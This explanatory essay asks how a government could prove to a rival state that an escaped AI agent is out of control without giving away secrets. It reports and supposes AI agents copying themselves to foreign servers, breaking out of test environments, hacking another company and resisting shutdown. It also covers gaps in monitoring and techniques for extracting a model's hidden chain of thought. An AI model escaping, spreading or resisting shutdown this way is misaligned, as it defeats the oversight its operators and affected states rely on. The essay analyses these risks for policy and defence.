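# Proving to a Rival State That an AI Is Out of Control Without Revealing Secrets

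## Why a state would warn a rival about a runaway AI

An advanced AI system could one day act outside anyone's control in several countries at once. The government of the country that built it would then need help from other governments, including competitors in AI that may suspect a lie. No one has yet worked out how to convince such a rival that the danger is real without revealing the secrets that would prove it. The problem involves AI safety, intelligence work and arms control.

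In a hypothetical case, a company in the United States is testing a new AI system when a copy of it leaves the company's computers. Two days later, copies are running on rented servers in Germany, Brazil and China. The German and Brazilian authorities shut down the copies in their countries within hours of a phone call, but the copies in China keep running and starting new ones elsewhere. The US government now needs the Chinese government to switch off machines in China, and at first it can offer no evidence beyond its own statement that the AI is out of control.

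The system in this story is an AI agent: a model joined to software that lets it run code, open web pages or send messages, through many steps, without a person approving each one. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, its weights, which training has fixed. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. As the agent works, the software around it can keep a transcript, the record of one run, with its inputs, actions and results. The transcript also takes in the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes while it works on a task. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. American engineers could send Beijing the hash of the weights file, and Chinese technicians could search their servers for a file with the same fingerprint without receiving the weights from anyone. (An agent that altered its copy even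 slightly would defeat the search.)

Of the steps in this scenario, the AI copying itself abroad has the least evidence behind it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged in February that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. It did cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", because its two studies on the subject pointed in opposite directions. But that review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and both judgements rest on models that are now old. GovTech reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models under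 test broke out of a confined environment, reached the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

### What "loss of control" means

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. For a warning, the useful part of this definition is that an AI system is acting outside its operators' authority, they cannot adequately constrain it, and it could cause harm, even if it has not done so yet.

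Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead grade loss of control by its outcome, using severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, though this may be very difficult or expensive. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They put the line between the first two grades at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

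The two definitions give different results early in an incident, when a warning would do the most good. On day two of the invented case, nobody has suffered much harm, so judged by damage so far the event is a deviation. Under RAND's definition control is already lost, because oversight has failed and the consequences could be catastrophic. The Apollo scale is based on 12 scenarios, found in a search of 130 works, that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate, the lowest being around $30 billion. It uses one dollar figure for both axes, so its chart cannot show an event that has done little damage so far but is very hard to stop.

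Other definitions differ even more. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this wording might already cover a coding assistant that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. In the US Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would apply when a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but it mostly tracks how common the worrying behaviours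 have become worldwide, which limits its use for grading a single escape.

A rival may not share any of these. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a Chinese scholar of military law, wrote that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, and proposed one. It covers a system that fails to operate in line with human objectives, or one that humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in. Li also includes terrorists using AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most Western authors would classify as misuse. Beijing could therefore misinterpret an American message containing only the words "loss of control". There is also no agreed point at which to send such a message. Somani and colleagues found no common framework for analysing these risks, no consensus on the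 best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response.

### Four reasons to warn, and the proof each one needs

The reporting party says an AI is out of control, and the receiving party must decide whether to believe it. How much proof the receiving party needs depends on what it is asked to do. If it gains B by acting on a true report and loses C by acting on a false one, a rough rule from decision theory is that acting is worthwhile when the probability that the report is true exceeds C/(B + C). For example, suppose the receiving party is asked to block a few network addresses, and would avert a net loss of 99 if the report is true but lose 1 if it is false. Blocking them is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 1% chance of being true. If B and C are equal, the probability must exceed 50%. Between rivals, C also includes whatever the reporting party would gain by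 lying.

**Getting servers shut down.** Washington asks for this in the invented case, and there are few good alternatives. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a private company to shut down a model, according to the German broadcaster DW, but the operator of a data centre in China has no reason to obey. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach. The options included an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear burst, and all of them carried significant limitations and risks. That leaves a choice, described in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), between coordinating with other states and violating their sovereignty.

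A state asking a rival to shut down a handful of servers can offer modest proof, because the rival can inspect its own territory. The rival may not even have to accept that an AI is out of control, since finding unknown software running on a stolen account is reason enough to cut it off. Larger shutdowns require stronger proof. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a hostile system into three classes: isolating particular targets, cutting up or closing networks, and shutting down power supplies while accepting catastrophic collateral damage. No government would black out a province on a tip from a rival. Even a request to switch off one server has a drawback, because it reveals where a copy of the weights is.

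A state may warn a rival so that the rival can defend itself. It makes no request and only passes on signs of the attack, such as network addresses or file hashes, which the rival checks against its own systems. A false alarm would waste some staff time and perhaps block a few legitimate connections, so the rival needs little proof, provided the data are safe to use.

It is also the strongest reason to warn quickly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that loss of developer control should trigger international escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a state must report even a single case of smallpox. They think such early triggers make sense when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the source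 of the danger and the damage. But when they applied their full set of criteria to ten real and structured incidents, the one in the loss-of-control category rated only an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support but not for coordinated action. If that one case is typical, most warnings may be of this modest kind.

A state might warn a rival so that the rival doesn't mistake the runaway AI for an attack. To the victim, a break-in by an escaped agent can look much like one by an agent that a government sent. States do use AI this way, and one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues tested was a state-backed, AI-assisted espionage campaign. So the rival has to reach a conclusion about people as well as software, namely that nobody ordered the break-in.

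It is hard to prove an absence of control, and the two sides might disagree about what would prove it. Li's glossary entry suggests borrowing two tests from international law for when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question. "Overall control" is looser and requires that the state organised, coordinated or planned the group's military actions, in addition to funding or equipping it. If these tests were applied to an AI system, a government that had planned the system's military operations could be responsible under the looser test even if no one ordered the particular attack.

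The proof needed also depends on what the rival is deciding. Serious doubt that the attack was deliberate may be enough to make the rival delay retaliation for a day. It would need far more proof to accept that the attack was an accident, because any state caught in a cyberattack would want to use the same excuse.

**Justifying a joint halt.** A government might want its rival to stop or slow the training of new models until both understand what went wrong. This requires far more proof than the other reasons for a warning. The rival would be giving up its own progress, and if the report is false, the reporting government may pull ahead. The rival would also have to believe that its own systems could fail in the same way, which is a broader claim than the report itself. Published research is not enough to establish that claim. Uuk and colleagues rated the case for loss of control as "weakly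 plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability, and found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use.

Politics makes a rival harder to convince. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that a growing number of Silicon Valley experts want a global agreement to slow AI down, but that the race with China stands in the way. Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Yet Chinese officials have been preparing for some of the same risks, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They seem to object more to the proposed remedy, and to who proposes it, than to the claim that the danger is real.

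In one hypothetical scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rogue AI takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. The international community "correctly identifies" the problem, every copy of the AI is deleted, and states then agree to restrict new training runs. The scenario doesn't explain how they identified the problem, and whatever proof they had came after the deaths.

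### Who has to prove what to whom

The task depends a good deal on which side holds the forensic evidence, the records and artefacts that investigators use to reconstruct what a system did and who or what directed it.

In the invented case, the developer's side reports its own system. It has the transcripts, the weights and the staff who ran the test, so it can in principle show almost everything, but nearly all of that evidence is secret. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it slightly more credible, though a government covering up a deliberate operation would make the same admission.

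A victim may instead accuse another country's system. The victim may be able to show from its own logs and any tools the intruder left behind that an AI agent carried out the intrusion, and perhaps whose agent it was. But it cannot see whether a person in the other country gave the order, because the accused side has those records. Any proof that control was lost therefore has to come from the accused side.

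Each state may also hold only part of the evidence, with the early events recorded on one side's computers and the later ones on the other's. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in together, but they are companies on good enough terms to share evidence. Rival governments would have to piece together their evidence while each wondered what the other was leaving out.

In all three situations, the evidence that would settle the matter is also what a competitor would most like to have. A full transcript can show how a system works and where its developer's defences failed. A summary reveals much less, but the reporting party could have made it up.

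No tested procedure exists for getting around this. Gruetzemacher calls verification "crucial, and very challenging" and leaves it outside the scope of the framework. US officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China in September 2026, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. For now, the methods have to come by analogy from four other fields. Cyber defenders share traces of attacks without revealing details of their own networks. Health agencies and chemical-weapons inspectors move dangerous samples between states that distrust each other. Arms-control researchers have developed ways to check a warhead without seeing its design, and cryptographers can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

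## What the claim that an AI is out of control has to establish

In the invented case, Washington's first message to Beijing might say only that an American AI is out of control and is running on Chinese servers. That message contains six claims, which Beijing would have to check separately because they need different evidence. No one party holds all of that evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that could support it | Who would hold it |
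|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity occurred | Server and network logs, stolen or damaged data, files the intruder left behind | The victim and its hosting company |
| An AI carried it out | The agent's transcript, calls to a model during the attack, unusually thorough work | The developer and cloud companies, and partly the victim |
| It was this AI | Developer's logs that match the victim's, or a weights file with the right hash | The developer, and whoever runs the server with the copy |
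| No human directed it | The agent's full instructions, staff messages, records of who authorised what | The developer, and perhaps its government |
| Its operators cannot stop it | Failed shutdown attempts, a list of copies still running | The developer and the companies hosting the copies |
| The danger continues and reaches the receiving party | Fresh activity on the receiving party's own networks | The receiving party |

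If the receiving party is one of the victims, it can check the first and last parts itself. The four in between depend largely on the reporting party's records. Small doubts also add up. If Beijing is 90% sure of each of the six parts, assuming the earlier ones hold, it should be only about 53% sure of the whole claim (0.9 to the sixth power).

Proving one part of the claim doesn't prove the next. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) treat three questions about a cyber operation separately: whose system carried it out, who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment. For example, they consider the technical evidence tying the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel strong, but no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it.

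### Whether an AI did it, and which one

The first part should be the easiest, because companies investigate break-ins every day. They have less practice telling an AI intruder from a human one. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, cites one expert who said that security staff do not currently record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it.

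The three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues questioned about behaviour doubted that timing would help, since an attacker can randomise the delays between actions and an AI could act only during office hours. They considered excessive thoroughness a better sign. To hide what code does, a human might disguise one function and rename a few variables, whereas an AI might disguise the whole codebase. Another sign was a mismatch between skill and goal, such as the abilities of a state intelligence service used on a trivial target. These are three people's opinions, and in June 2026 there was no confirmed case to test them on. The study offers the signs as a way to separate an autonomous AI from one under human direction, but thoroughness seems poorly suited to that, because an agent can do extra work with almost no effort whether or not a person gave the order.

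Identifying the particular AI usually takes records from both the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees the requests and the accounts they came from. The hosting company has logs linking every model call to a customer, but it can't tell which of its many sessions did the damage. In the Hugging Face case, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in material the agent is about to read. The hosting company then searches for the string in its logs from the short period around that time.

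This method assumes that the hosting company is honest, which a rival government would not. It also fails if an escaped copy runs on its own weights, because that copy makes no calls to the company's servers. In the invented case, a hash of the weights file would be more useful.

The fifth part concerns what the operators can still do. A developer can show that it revoked an agent's passwords and that copies of it kept running, but it will struggle to show that it had nothing left to try. It may not know how many copies there are. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace.

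### Misuse, malfunction and disowned operations

A rival that accepts the first three parts may still consider other explanations, such as criminal misuse, in which a person directs the AI towards harm. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that in earlier AI hacking, adversaries gave explicit instructions and a human stayed involved to some degree, whereas the Hugging Face break-in reportedly had neither feature. Payment details, customer accounts and the instructions typed into the system can expose a criminal.

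But a crime can turn into loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a person who releases a capable agent without safeguards and tells it to "survive and spread". That person may be no more able to stop it than anyone else. Beijing would then need to know that the person cannot stop the agent, and the fact that a human released it would matter mainly for the criminal investigation.

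In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends the harm and the operators can still switch the system off. A model can also misbehave because someone attacked it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists several kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It also lists the possibility that the model worked as designed and did harm without any attack. To show that no human directed the AI, the reporting party has to rule out its own staff and also outsiders, such as a third country's intelligence service that might have hijacked the agent. Investigators with full access to the model can compare its weights with a clean copy and look for planted behaviour. A rival without that access would be less confident about the cause.

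An agent can also do something its developer never expected without breaking any rule. Several OpenAI agents accessed outside databases in 2026, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to calling these agents "rogue" because OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted them from doing this, and he thinks the word excuses the company. To show that an agent exceeded its authority, a developer therefore needs the instructions and permissions that were in force before the incident.

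The explanation a rival will worry about most is a disowned state operation, in which a government orders an attack and blames a runaway AI when the victim notices. The harm is real, an AI did it, and the government may even identify the right AI. Its only false claims are that nobody directed the AI and, perhaps, that nobody can stop it.

### Why the absence of a human director is the hardest part

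An investigator may need only one message to prove that someone gave an order, but proving that nobody did would require ruling out every way an order could have reached the system, including a conversation in a corridor.

An investigator would naturally start with the AI's transcripts. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an open-source AI assistant called OpenClaw on a test machine, compared copies of the machine's disk before and after each action, and found that the transcripts were the richest evidence. They suggest that an investigator can use transcripts to sort each action into one of four groups: the user ordered it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it without a prompt, or the origin is unclear.

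Even a genuine transcript can be misleading, because when OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a second agent, the instruction can appear in the second agent's transcript under the label "user", as if a person had typed it. Rerunning the incident may not help either, because the same request can produce different behaviour. When Gruber and Hilgert requested a reminder, OpenClaw could schedule a job or edit a text file.

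The chain of thought is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies increasingly encrypt the full text and release only summaries, and models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recording what groups of AI agents do. It treats an agent's account of its own reasoning as something to explain and gives it no weight as testimony. It also assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects". An investigation under this design that finds no cause may report only that it found none within the limits of its search, and may not treat this as exoneration.

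Even a complete and genuine transcript would not be enough to prove that an AI is out of control. Malik and colleagues point out that a commander authorises an autonomous weapon before the attack happens, and so can deny knowing what it would do. Suppose an agent's transcript contains no human message for three days. The agent may have escaped, or an officer may have given it orders on the first day and left it to work. Earlier research on tracing cyberattacks is of limited use here because it assumes that a human operator directs each action, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026).

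An intelligence service could also stage an accident. It could deliberately leave a hole in a test environment, set a task whose easiest solution goes through the target's network, and give its real instructions aloud rather than in writing. The resulting transcript would be entirely authentic.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a rival

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To apply it, the receiving party converts its starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

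Suppose Beijing thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If it then receives evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. A transcript with no human messages in it is much weaker evidence, because a covert operator would leave one almost as often as an out-of-control AI would. Such a transcript might be only 1.1 times more likely if the claim is true, which would raise the odds to 0.275 and the probability to about 22%. That is still enough to justify blocking a few network addresses, which needed only 1% in the earlier example, but not a step that needs more than 50%.

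More evidence of the same sort adds up slowly. Raising Beijing's confidence in the claim from 20% to just over 50% would take fifteen independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Items from a single transcript are not independent, because anyone who could stage one could stage the others.

The ratio also depends on which explanations the receiving party considers. Suppose Beijing initially assigns 20% to loss of control, 40% to criminals and 40% to a disowned American operation. The Americans then show it internal company records that it would expect to see with a probability of 55% if control was lost, 5% if criminals were responsible and 50% if Washington was. Loss of control rises to 33%, but the disowned operation rises to 61%, because the records count mainly against the criminal explanation, which falls to 6%.

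These figures are invented. There are very few real incidents, so a government would have to estimate the ratios by judgement, and a rival might judge differently. The most useful evidence would be the kind a covert operator would rarely leave, such as signs that the agent had badly damaged its own country's systems or wasted valuable secret access on a worthless target.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

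A government's beliefs about its attacker can decide what it does next, at least in a simulation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior US officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which had to advise the president.

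Between 11 and 14 people took part in each run. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, seven of them "principals", and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one.

In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. They also heard reports of similar attacks worldwide, but not who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking control of factories, and their motives were unknown.

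The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

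While the attacker was unknown, they looked for steps that would make sense regardless, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options. They also wanted better ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

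Players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They suggested setting up a back channel with Beijing in advance, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

An exercise like this records what informed people say they would want, which may differ from what a government would do with lives and careers at stake. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, and Smith and colleagues drew their themes from notes of the discussions, without a statistical test. Nobody played the Chinese government. The biggest limitation for judging a warning between rivals is that the organisers supplied the answer in the second turn, so no player had to decide whether to believe a Chinese statement that the agents had escaped. We therefore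 can't learn from the exercise how much proof would have been enough.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a government's cyber command orders an agent to spy on one foreign ministry. The agent breaks in, but then spreads to hospitals in other countries and does not stop when its operators tell it to. *Just Security* warns that losing control of agents that hack for governments could have far higher stakes than the Hugging Face incident and lead to escalation.

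Here a human directed the first break-in, but perhaps not the attacks on hospitals. The reporting party therefore has to say which actions were out of its control and when control ended, which means admitting to the spying. Outsiders may never learn when control ended unless the party tells them. US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017, but according to Malik and colleagues, no public record shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine.

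The government would still be responsible for the agent's actions after losing control of it. The tests that Li borrowed from international law concern armed groups outside the state. Malik and colleagues argue that a simpler rule covers a system operated by a state's own cyber command: the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried out the act. The receiving party could accept that nobody ordered the attacks on hospitals, help shut the agent down, and still demand compensation.

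In the other case, a state could stop its system but prefers not to. The only sure method may be to wipe the data centre that holds its best model, or the agent may be hurting a rival more than it hurts the state. The state can then tell the truth about everything except whether it can stop the agent. Some definitions of loss of control make this deception easier. Bengio and colleagues include cases where regaining control is extremely costly, and a government could describe a shutdown as extremely costly when it is merely unwelcome.

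The receiving party can ask which measures the operators have tried, which remain and what downsides each would have. It can then request one of the remaining measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre. A state that was content to let the agent run would be more likely to refuse, but a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, since hospitals might depend on the same data centre.

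## What the evidence would give away, and why a rival would doubt it

In the invented case, Washington could answer Beijing's questions most quickly by handing over all its records. It would almost certainly refuse because the records contain secrets, so Beijing would have to judge an incomplete report.

### The secrets and the evidence that exposes them

| Secret | Evidence that would expose it | What a rival could do with it |
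|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy of the file, or the address of a server running one | Run the model and remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | Chain of thought, the agent's instructions, the tasks its developer was testing it on | Improve its own models |
| Capability level | Transcripts of hard tasks, with the time each took | Judge how far behind it is, and perhaps sabotage the leader |
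| Undisclosed software flaws | The commands the agent used to break in | Break into other systems before anyone fixes the flaw |
| Gaps in monitoring | A timeline of what the operators missed, records of failed shutdown attempts | Evade the same monitoring |
| Intelligence sources | Intercepted messages, or knowledge of what is running on foreign servers | Find the source and close it |

The weights are probably the most valuable item in the table, but they are also the easiest to leave out, because Beijing could search for exact copies using only a hash. It would need the weights themselves only for a deeper check, such as testing whether a third country had planted hidden behaviour in the model.

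Engineers can delete names and code from a transcript, but the AI's capability is much harder to hide because it is part of the claim. Once Beijing believes that an AI escaped its developer and survived two days of attempts to shut it down, it knows that the AI is good at escaping and at resisting shutdown.

Evidence of failure is sensitive for a different reason. To show that it cannot stop the agent, a developer has to list the defences that failed. The commands that show how the agent got out may also be a working break-in tool.

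A single fact can reveal an intelligence source. Suppose Washington knows about the AI's copies in China only because it has been reading a Chinese cloud company's internal messages. If it names the servers, Beijing will ask how Washington knew, and may find out.

Some of these secrets lose their value quickly. A software flaw is worth much less once the software's maker has released a fix and customers have installed it, whereas an intelligence source may be worth protecting for decades. Washington could hold back the details of a flaw until the fix is out, but copies of the AI would keep spreading while it waited.

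### Distillation and the value of a transcript

A rival could also use transcripts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the practice "adversarial" when someone does it covertly or against the model owner's terms.

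Distillers especially want a model's chain of thought because it reflects how the model reaches its answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to extract it even when a company hides the full text. A distiller can ask a model to explain its reasoning on hard science problems, to criticise and improve reasoning that the distiller supplies, or to grade another model's answer and justify the grade. Distillers also want examples of agents using tools and writing code to complete whole tasks. A transcript from a runaway agent would contain both, so a rival would not need to trick the model into revealing them. The transcript would also come from a model that may not be on sale anywhere, recorded while it did something very difficult.

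American officials would have to approve handing this over soon after accusing Chinese companies of stealing the same kind of material. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said these companies had been distilling Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. To avoid detection, the companies allegedly spread requests over many accounts and platforms and used intermediaries that hid who was asking.

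The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also accused MiniMax of extracting chain-of-thought data. One technique in the advisory is to let a model answer a question and then ask it how it might have reasoned, which can reveal its hidden chain of thought. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

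China replied the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

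The two sides disagree less about distillation itself than these statements suggest. The American agencies acknowledged that distillation is common in legitimate work, but objected to the scale and to how the companies got access. The commerce ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the alleged fake accounts.

The loss from sharing the transcripts of one incident would probably be modest but real. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. A few hundred transcripts would add little to a collection of that size. But a small set can matter if it is good. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) describes an open model that beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics after training on just 1,000 questions with reasoning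 text originally drawn from a Google model. The base model was already capable, as the leading Chinese models are. The developer's instructions and test designs might be worth more to a rival than the reasoning text.

The advisory also gives Beijing a reason to distrust any transcript it receives. The agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Chinese officials therefore know that the US government has recommended giving some Chinese users doctored text.

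### What Beijing would suspect

Beijing might think the report is a trick to slow China down. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could "never get ahead" of the United States in AI, so a request for a joint halt in training would look like a way to keep China behind. A request for help with three particular servers would raise much less suspicion.

Washington could also use the report to get into Chinese networks. It might offer a scanning program that contains spyware, or request server logs that show how a network is laid out. Even a truthful answer such as "we found two copies" would show Washington how well Chinese monitoring works. This worry has a precedent. In January 1999, *The New York Times* reported that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. Beijing could protect itself by accepting a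 list of hashes, running its own search and saying nothing about the result. That would be enough for its own defence, but Washington wouldn't know whether the copies were gone.

Or Washington may have ordered an attack and now wants to disown it. A government would usually keep quiet about an operation nobody had noticed, but once the operation is discovered, it has an obvious reason to blame a runaway AI. A warning that arrives before Beijing has detected anything is better evidence that the AI is out of control than the same warning a day after detection. It isn't conclusive, because a government that expects discovery within hours might give the warning early to look honest.

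### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest party. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap, and that it generally carries less as those interests diverge. Neither government wants a runaway agent in its power grid, so Beijing might learn something from a phone call alone, but it would learn less if the caller also asked China to stop training its models.

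A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for an honest sender but not for a liar. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model in which workers use education to show employers their ability. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to a government that really has lost control of an AI, and 30 to one that only wants to slow its rival. If a step would harm either government by 40, only the honest one would have reason to take it, since it would still gain 60 while the liar would lose 10.

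This doesn't work against every liar. A government trying to avoid retaliation for an attack might also value being believed at 100, and would gladly pay the 40. To expose it, the step has to cost a liar more than it costs an honest government. Nobody has tried the following steps as signals in an AI dispute between states, but the same reasoning suggests which might help:

- **Admitting the failure in public.** This would embarrass the government and could expose the developer to lawsuits. It costs a liar about as much as an honest government, so it is weak evidence against a disowned attack.
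- **Switching off the same model at home.** An honest government would want to do this anyway. A government trying to slow its rival would be giving up part of its own lead, at least if outsiders could confirm that the model was off. A government disowning an attack might consider a few weeks without one model a small price.
- **Giving up the agent's access.** Washington could hand over the passwords and break-in methods that the agent is still using, so that Beijing can lock it out. An honest government wants the agent locked out, whereas a spy agency would be ending its own operation. The signal is weaker if the agency already has what it came for, and it may mean revealing an undisclosed software flaw.
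- **Promising to pay if the report proves false.** This costs an honest government nothing, but it frightens a liar only if the truth is likely to come out, and covert operators plan on the assumption that it won't.

If China suspects that the government launched an attack and is disowning it, giving up access seems the most useful of these measures, because an honest government would want the measure to work and a lying one would want it to fail. Switching off the model is better suited to the suspicion that the claim is a trick to slow China down.

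### Why withheld evidence need not mean a bluff

Beijing might reason that a government with good evidence would show it, so one that shows nothing must have none. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each formalized this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than their customers. Economists call the result "unraveling".

Suppose we measure the strength of Washington's evidence by how confident Beijing would be in the report after seeing it, from 0% to 100%, and Beijing initially considers every strength equally likely. Washington can show the evidence or withhold it, but cannot fake it. If Washington stayed silent whatever its evidence, Beijing would assume the average strength, 50%. Washington would then do better to show any evidence stronger than that. Knowing this, Beijing would take silence to mean a strength below 50%, and would assume 25%. Washington would then do better to show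 evidence between 25% and 50% too, which would lower Beijing's estimate after silence to 12.5%, and so on. In the end, Washington would withhold only worthless evidence.

The argument assumes that disclosure does Washington no harm. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops that assumption. Suppose showing the evidence hurts Washington as much as losing 20 percentage points of Beijing's confidence would. The unraveling then stops at 40%. A government with evidence of exactly that strength gets 40 − 20 = 20 by showing it and also 20 by staying silent, because Beijing takes silence to mean evidence of average strength between 0% and 40%. If the harm is more than 50 points, no government discloses, and Beijing learns nothing from silence.

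It also assumes that the receiver knows the evidence exists. Ronald Dye relaxed that assumption in 1985. Suppose again that disclosure does Washington no harm, but there is an even chance that it has no evidence it could show. If it has none, the report is still 50% likely to be true, as it was at the start. Beijing cannot tell a government with nothing to show from one hiding weak evidence. The unraveling then stops at about 41%, so Washington can withhold evidence that would leave Beijing less confident than that. This is also how confident Beijing should be in the report when Washington shows no evidence.

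Both assumptions fail for a runaway AI. Disclosure gives away secrets, and Beijing doesn't know which logs the developer kept or whether the agent deleted some of them. Better evidence probably also gives away more, so a government might show a dull server log and withhold the full transcript that would settle the matter. In the standard models, by contrast, the best evidence is disclosed first.

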